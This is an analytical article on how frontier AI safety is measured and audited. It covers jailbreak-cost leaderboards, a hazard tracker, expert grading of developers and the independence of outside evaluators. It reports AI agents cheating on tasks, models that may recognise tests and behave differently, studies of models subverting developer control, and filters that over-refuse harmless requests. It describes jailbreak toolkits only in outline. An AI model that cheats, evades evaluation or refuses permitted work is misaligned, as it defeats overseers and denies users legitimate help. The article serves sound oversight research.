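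FAR.AI's own leaderboard, launched in July 2026, avoids some of these judgements by measuring how hard safeguards are to defeat. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes running the same attacks against four leading models under the same conditions. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components and built a toolkit that automatically recombined them. They then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts asking for help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks.

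The leaderboard counts only universal jailbreaks, which work for over 75% of a domain's harmful requests. FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find such a jailbreak in each model. In a simplified example, if each candidate costs 50 cents to try and one in 200 works, an attacker will spend about $100 on average to find one that works.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
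|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for one that worked in every domain; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

A price is easier to understand than a percentage, and it fits how attackers behave. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the public's safety depends heavily on whichever capable, publicly available model has the weakest safeguards. The cost gap between Grok and the models with the strongest safeguards is more than 200-fold, so small errors in the estimates would hardly matter. The size of the gap is also good evidence that strong safeguards are possible today, because two companies have already built them.

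The high figures are less reassuring than they look. FAR.AI describes $14,000 as a minimum because it found no universal jailbreak in either model and so couldn't measure the actual cost. That sum might deter a curious teenager, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. The estimates also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

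The ranking also leaves out how much damage each jailbreak could do. Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Jailbreaks do differ in severity, and a severity scale is meant to account for this. But the point is a weak defence of Gemini's result, because a universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests in a domain, and FAR.AI chose domains where the harm could be very great. Anthropic, whose model did well, told WIRED that the findings reflected its sustained investment in safeguards.

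#### A minimum standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that every frontier model should withstand. Version 1.0 covers a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and systematic combinations of them. FAR.AI included only attacks that at least one developer's deployed defences already stop, so a company that falls short cannot claim that the problem is unsolved. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more thoroughly.

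The standard is more useful for failing models than for passing them, because a model that fails has a weakness its developer could have fixed with known methods. Passing means that the model resisted a known list of attacks, which its developer may have trained it on. FAR.AI says that passing does not certify a model as secure, and it has held some attacks back. The standard also depends on what the best companies already do, so it would stop rising if they stopped improving.

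### Ranking models by how often they fail

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a much larger public record of test results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks, although not every model has taken every test. Two of the main benchmarks measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Another measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Three of the newest models scored as follows, with lower figures being better:

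| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Models from the same company can differ widely in how often they cheat. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice the rate for Gemini 4 Neon. A buyer should therefore look up the specific model rather than rely on the company's reputation.

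The safeguard figures are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards within about 50 attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's within about 12. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and developers can ban accounts that keep making suspicious requests. Even so, a model with a 1.4% failure rate needs other protections, such as monitoring for repeated attempts.

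Averages can also hide where the failures are. A cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheats rarely in all of them, or that it cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the others. The difference would matter to a customer whose work resembled that scenario.

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It gets new attacks from public competitions, in which people try to break models without knowing which model they are attacking. It has held 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes.

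The November 2026 competition drew 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The break rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke anything at all, so the average success rate is a poor measure of what the best attackers can do. But competitions are a good way to find attacks that a fixed list would miss, and Gray Swan can then run those attacks against every model.

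#### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would come top of any ranking based only on broken safeguards because it would be impossible to jailbreak. This matters for real models because Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its earlier models and accepted that the filters would block more harmless requests. FAR.AI's ranking reflects the benefit of that choice but not the harmless requests it blocks, such as those from a security team trying to protect a hospital.

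Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how reliably models both refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test. The index is a better guide for choosing a model for everyday use, but it is less useful for assessing catastrophic risks, because an excellent record on harmless questions could offset a weakness that matters much more. Showing the two results separately is more informative than combining them into a single score.

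### Asking experts to grade companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks experts twice a year to judge AI developers on practices that attacks on a model cannot reveal. These include whether a developer protects whistleblowers, has a plan for much more powerful systems, and lets outsiders test its models before release. The fourth edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026.

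FLI's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They graded against absolute standards rather than ranking the companies, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI converted the grades to numbers, with an A worth 4.0, a C worth 2.0 and an F worth 0, then averaged them within each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

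| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
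| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Expert judgement is most useful where no good test exists. Existential safety, which covers a company's plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, was the weakest domain across the industry, and reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, a change that no jailbreak test could have detected.

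#### How the averages work

The scores are a more precise guide than the letters. FLI appears to round down, so a company gets a letter only when its score reaches that letter's full value. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C because its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five reviewers graded each domain, two of them each raising one mark from C to C+ would have been about enough to restore OpenAI's C+. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have received a B−, and only Mistral, rather than three companies, would have received an F. The large gap between Google DeepMind's and Meta's scores means much more than the 0.01 between Z.ai's and Alibaba's.

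Averaging also lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. A company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would score 3.33, or a B+. That may be fair for a general report, but a reader who thinks existential safety matters most should use the grade for that domain instead of the overall grade.

FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. A domain score of 2.0 could come from three reviewers who all gave a C, or from one A, one C and one F. Publishing the range of grades for each domain would show the disagreement without naming anyone. FLI acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistent grading, and it provides the experts' written comments to explain the results.

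#### Disclosure or safety?

Companies can gain marks simply by being open. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and that domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. One of the ten is whether the company answered FLI's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement organised by FLI that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Disclosure also counts in other domains, such as risk assessment, where one indicator is how openly a company describes its elicitation methods.

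The results fit the suspicion that companies score higher when they are more open. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. This doesn't prove that the survey changed the ranking, because companies that answer surveys may also take more care over safety. The reviewers also gave xAI an F for current harms, a grade based largely on benchmarks and incidents and much less on what a company discloses.

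Z.ai scored higher than Meta on current harms, the domain that comes closest to measuring safety, with a C− against Meta's D−. Meta still finished well ahead overall, mainly because it did better on risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, where reviewers depend on what a company publishes or tells them. Meta may manage risk better than Z.ai, or it may only document more of what it does.

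FLI writes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It cannot check companies' claims independently and has to assume that their official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation "given the high stakes involved". It says it chose indicators for which outsiders can find meaningful differences between companies, and left out practices that are almost always secret, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft. It also tries to grade practice where it can. The risk assessment and current harms categories are supposed to cover, respectively, tests that companies have done and outcomes.

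Reviewers also have good reason to mark down companies that don't disclose their results, because otherwise a company with bad results would do best to publish nothing. But the incentive to disclose is imperfect, because a company that reports its own accidents gives reviewers grounds for a lower grade on current harms, while a company that hides them may avoid one. An F for a silent company is also weaker evidence of danger than an F for a company whose tests went badly. Customers comparing models should distinguish between the two, though a government deciding which companies to question might treat them alike.

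FAR.AI's results offer a rough check on the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a C for current harms. Yet breaking Gemini's safeguards cost under $300, while breaking OpenAI's would cost at least $14,000. The Index covers much more than jailbreaks, and four models are too few to show how well the two methods agree. But jailbreak resistance is important, and the experts' grades did not reflect this gap of more than 40-fold. The experts could not have used the leaderboard, which came out eight weeks after FLI stopped collecting evidence. If FLI includes such results in its next edition, the grades for current harms will depend more on how well models withstand attacks.

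## Are the evaluators independent?

FAR.AI could rank xAI's safeguards last without asking xAI, because anyone can attack a publicly released model. Testing a model before its release, or finding out how it was trained, requires the developer's permission. Developers usually set terms when they give permission, and those terms can affect what an evaluator finds and what the public hears.

### Five kinds of influence

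Independence is easier to judge as five separate questions: who selects the evaluator, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls the report's text, and who can end the relationship. They need separate answers because a developer can give up one of these powers and keep the other four.

In September, METR (2026) published a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final wording. METR disclosed all this, so readers can see that the summary is mainly an expert second opinion on Anthropic's evidence.

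The power to end the relationship is the hardest to see, because it can influence evaluators even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model may soften the wording of a report without being asked.

### How payment biases findings

In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists financial accounting, credit ratings and food safety among the examples. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to report what the client wants to hear. Companies shop around for lenient auditors, and auditors learn that a reputation for leniency brings in work. Audit quality also falls, because an auditor who already knows what they will report can save money by skipping the measurements.

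Suppose a softened report protects future business worth *V*, the chance that somebody exposes it is *q*, and exposure would cost the auditor *P* in fines and lost reputation. Softening the report then pays whenever

*V* > *q* × *P*

If a client's business is worth $1 million to the auditor (*V*) and the chance of exposure is 1% (*q*), the cost of exposure has to exceed $100 million to deter a purely self-interested auditor. If somebody rechecks one report in five and always spots the problem, the threshold falls to $5 million. A reformer can therefore lower *V* by ending the client's control over the auditor's income, or raise *q* by checking the auditor's work, and an experiment in India did both.

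### The Gujarat pollution experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the scheme that Duflo and colleagues studied, each factory hired a private firm to measure its pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the factory and the state regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

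The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 of them, chosen at random, under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
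4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran backchecks at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. In 29% of audits there, the auditor reported pollution within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, probably because a spotless result would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to file a false pass, a fall of about 80%.

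In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly at the factories where the new terms applied, so better auditors do not explain the difference. Higher pay alone is not a good explanation either, because the average fee rose by only 21,000 rupees, while the researchers estimated that taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them.

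About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. Around 30% of the factories submitted no audit in a given year, under either system. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

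### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that honesty depended on the terms of the work. The same firms in Gujarat were fairly honest under one set of terms and often dishonest under another, but arguments about AI evaluators often focus on the evaluators' personal integrity.

Paying evaluators centrally is probably the easiest part to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, since developers currently choose which outsiders assess their safety claims. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* bases its model on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of steam boiler inspection, and argues for setting up trusted institutions before the first disaster. Developers could still pay for evaluations through a common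 fund, as long as they had no say in who received the money.

Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of organisations can check whether a model learned to deceive during training, whereas dozens of firms in Gujarat could measure the same few pollutants. A workable compromise might be for a public body to pick from a shortlist of qualified evaluators and let the developer object only for stated reasons, such as a security risk.

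A second evaluator could backcheck the results by rerunning a random fifth of the tests on the same version of a model and comparing the scores. This would expose careless or dishonest work, but it would not reveal that a test is invalid, because two honest evaluators who run the same invalid test will get the same wrong answer. Pollution backchecks avoid this problem because the readings do measure how dirty the air is. Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could turn on its filters just for the day. A model that recognises a test could similarly behave differently while being tested, and making evaluators independent would not prevent that.

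The biggest difference between Gujarat and AI is what happens after an honest report. Gujarat's factories cleaned up because the regulator punished serious violations surprisingly often. Most outside evaluators of AI report to the developer and the public, and neither the evaluators nor their readers can cut off a developer's electricity, as the regulator could a factory's. Independent evaluation would make AI reports more honest, but it would reduce harm much less than it did in Gujarat unless somebody had the power to act on the reports.

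### The AEF-1 standard

For now, the field relies mainly on disclosure. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce is itself a non-profit evaluator, so evaluators are writing the rules for their own independence. Doctors and accountants have done the same, but outsiders still have good reason to read the rules closely.

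Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, did so and found a gap in each of the main clauses on conflicts of interest:

| Clause | What it asks for | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer of the tested system had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of the developer's competitors |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest | Conflicts that no specific question covers, such as shares given to a sister |
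| 2.4(3) | The evaluator disclosed equity stakes, including any that a competitor holds in it | The stake itself, once disclosed |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator stated whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

Bak-Coleman adds that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Other fields are stricter. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. When American heart associations write medical guidelines, they count a tie to a competitor as relevant. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

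These gaps have mattered in practice. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. "No" was still an accurate answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, but METR disclosed the talks anyway. In another case, a researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and received credit on a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

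Discussing a job with the company is a more serious conflict than having worked there, because the evaluator stands to gain by pleasing the company. A former employee might be too kind to old colleagues or too hard on them. Both gaps would be easy to close by asking evaluators where they have worked in the past four years and whether they have any job offers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for its own programme.

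A checklist cannot remove an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. Bak-Coleman also raises this problem, which applies just as much to evaluators who take no money. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and free use of their models, and without that access it could do little of its present work. In the formula above, an unpaid evaluator's *V* is smaller but not zero.

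### The open letter

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, and the Forum responded with an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
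2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
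4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff. Customers' data can be an exception.

More than 100 people initially signed the letter, and Transluce now puts the number above 200. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also the heads of several evaluation organisations that would gain work and influence if companies met the letter's five conditions. That interest does not make the conditions wrong. They are stricter than AEF-1 in some respects, especially on commercial ties and retaliation, and two of them apply to evaluators as well as developers.

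### METR at Anthropic

METR's team began work at Anthropic on 12 August, before the letter came out, and stayed until 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The team interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is too generous to the programme, because METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, without the legal authority that bank examiners have.

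The team wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of the change was due to AI. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

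Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to messier work.

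#### The disagreement over "a factor of 2"

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled, so the difference between a speed-up of "about two" and "less than two" matters. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below "a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was only slightly under two. Anthropic leaned towards thinking this estimate was too high, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

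Anthropic's public statement was defensible, given its central estimate. But it left out the company's doubt, so readers could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold. METR could point this out only because it had seen both versions, which is a strong argument for embedding evaluators. Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Outside pressure may have prompted the declaration, but Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

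#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and its redactions removed most of the key evidence. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because if the assessment is right that AI is speeding up research, publishing the details could speed up the race between AI developers.

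Anthropic's right to redact is still broader than the letter's third condition, which limits redactions to five purposes and a fixed period. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Redaction on this scale is new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text.

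Anthropic has said it cannot veto METR's reports, and METR's freedom to publish its main conclusions supports that claim. But when a company removes most of the best evidence, readers have to take the conclusions on trust. The more a developer redacts, the more a report's value depends on the evaluator's independence.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. In November the company announced a pilot with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what he promised, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

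| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
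| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings made public |

#### Scope

OpenAI decides how much access each assessor gets. Transluce can use a handful of models, selected tests and many records of earlier runs. It can ask for more, and OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This rule takes little effort to follow and is useful because it makes refusals part of the findings. The people Transluce sends also need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That is reasonable for a company with secrets to protect, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a harsh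 critic.

#### Redaction and delay

Transluce controls its own text, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay may give the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but a finding published after a model's release can no longer affect the decision to release it.

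A stricter rule bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings and can hear complaints from Transluce directly. The committee might act on a serious finding, but outsiders could not check whether it did.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the agreement. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI redact confidential evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against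 reports based on rumour, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's frank remark about a problem out of the report. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

#### Goodfire

Goodfire fits the letter's first condition worst. It sells tools for studying the inside of models and will use its own platform at OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still holds that stake or has any control over Goodfire. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose a current stake but could then continue the work.

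Goodfire is closer to an expert supplier than an outside evaluator, because the main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but calling all four organisations "assessors" hides the difference between these roles.

#### The two programmes against the letter

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | No payment; METR wrote the report, subject to broad redactions | Much the same for Transluce; commercial ties for Goodfire |
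| Several evaluators, open disagreement | One team with high access, which published its disagreements with the company | Four organisations with separate subjects |
| Transparency | METR described what was missing; most of the best evidence was redacted | Transluce and Apollo can describe their limits; no public results on internal-only models for Transluce |
| Protection from retaliation | METR kept its access after criticising the company | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |
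| Access like a senior employee's | High, but not unrestricted | Selected models, records and staff |

Anthropic's programme gave one evaluator deeper access than OpenAI's gives, though OpenAI's includes more evaluators. Neither meets all five conditions. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilot because nobody forced the company to run it, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found its terms unacceptable. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while still negotiating the second assessment. The letter's fourth condition was meant to remove this kind of pressure.

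### Do evaluators lend developers credibility?

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, thinks that outside evaluators do more harm than good, partly because they depend on the companies they evaluate. Developers decide whether evaluators get access, when they get it and what they must keep secret. Alfour reports hearing from insiders that they could not criticise AI companies publicly without losing access. Evaluators also present the companies as partners on their websites. Alfour thinks that evaluators help the companies with public relations, and that the public takes the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation is not urgent.

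Alfour also objects that evaluations put the burden of proof in the wrong place. If experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its makers should have to show that it is safe. Evaluators instead let development continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, even though they admit their tests cannot establish safety. Alfour argues that a dangerous result would change little without a law obliging the company to act, and that the effort spent on evaluations could have gone into campaigning for such a law.

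Defenders reply that such laws have begun to appear, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped bring them about. Legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists and that people know how to run. One defender compares this with American drug regulation, where manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, when public outcry over a disaster combined with decades of groundwork by earlier regulators.

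METR's record is evidence against the strongest version of the claim about dependence, because METR publicly contradicted a developer and was still invited back. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review concluding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found significant problems with the analysis and judged that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before, and METR then criticised the next report as well.

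METR may be an exception. It is the best-known evaluator, so a developer that shut it out would attract bad publicity, while few people would notice if a small organisation lost its access. Nobody publishes a list of evaluators that developers have stopped inviting. The worry seems real, because people who run evaluation organisations asked for protection against retaliation in the Forum's letter, so they presumably think it could happen.

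Alfour's point about credibility is harder to answer, because a developer gains credibility from every outside assessment it can mention, whatever the assessor was allowed to see. The Mythos 5.1 summary appeared in Anthropic's document about the model, where a hurried reader could mistake it for an independent test. Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating the terms of their assessment at the top, as METR did, and by refusing to let a developer edit the text.

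Who should bear the burden of proof is a separate question about what the law should require. A government could put the burden on developers and still need outside evaluators to check their evidence. Alfour therefore makes a strong case against substituting evaluations for regulation, but a weaker one for stopping evaluations.

### Shared friends and funders

Critics also object that the evaluators and developers come from the same small community. Much of it grew up around effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, supported Apollo Research at the start and had also given money to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive later joined Anthropic, and METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. In an earlier post about the AI Evaluator Forum, Bak-Coleman criticised its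 members' ties to the industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff moving back and forth.

Some people involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. That answers only part of the criticism, since the standard has no requirements about donors' stakes in AI companies or where staff worked last year. Others defend the movement of staff between AI developers and evaluators. They argue that very few people understand frontier models well enough to test them and most of those people have worked at a developer, so evaluators hire from developers much as financial regulators hire from banks. Critics, they say, should point to particular decisions that evaluators got wrong instead of inferring bias from old jobs and friendships.

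The Gujarat results partly support the defenders, because changing the terms made the same auditors more honest. But better terms cannot correct an honest mistake that everyone involved shares. Suppose each of four evaluators has a 40% chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. If they have the same training, read the same papers and share blind spots, the chance could be close to 40%, in which case the other three evaluators add almost nothing to the first.

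The shared outlook does not always favour developers. People who entered the field because they feared a catastrophe may be harder on a company about deceptive models than a neutral auditor would be, and pay less attention to discrimination or privacy. Including different viewpoints, as the letter calls for, would help, but OpenAI's four assessors are not especially varied. All of them study how models behave or what happens inside them, and according to Alfour two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire. To find out what this group is missing, a developer could give the next place to a team from outside it, such as auditors from aviation or medicine working with an AI specialist.

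## How much must evaluators see?

What evaluators can conclude depends on what the developer shows them and how long they have to examine it. Aviation auditors might notice things that AI specialists miss, but they would learn little if the developer only let them chat with the finished model.

### What each kind of access is for

Each kind of access lets evaluators check claims that they would otherwise have to take on trust:

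| Access | What it involves | A claim outsiders cannot properly check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Querying before release | Sending prompts and reading the answers | The model that goes on sale next month will refuse to help with a cyberattack |
| A version without safeguards | Testing a copy that seldom refuses and has no filters | The model does not know how to make a pathogen, as opposed to declining to say |
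| Reasoning traces | Reading what the model writes while it works | The model passed without remarking that it was being tested |
| Fine-tuning | Training a copy further on the evaluator's own data | A little retraining would not bring back a dangerous ability |
| Activations and weights | Studying the numbers inside the model | The model did not silently recognise the test |
| Training records | Reading data lists, logs and accounts of computing use | The developer removed dangerous material from the training data |
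| Staff interviews | Asking people how they work | Staff follow the written release procedure when a deadline is close |
| Governance papers | Reading minutes, approvals and incident reports | The people who approved the release had seen the worst test result |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model itself into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only query the model and read its output. Grey-box access gives them a partial view of its internal workings, and white-box access gives them a full view. The paper classifies reasoning traces as black-box access, but a glossary published the same month classifies them as grey-box, so a report should list what the evaluators could access instead of relying on the label.

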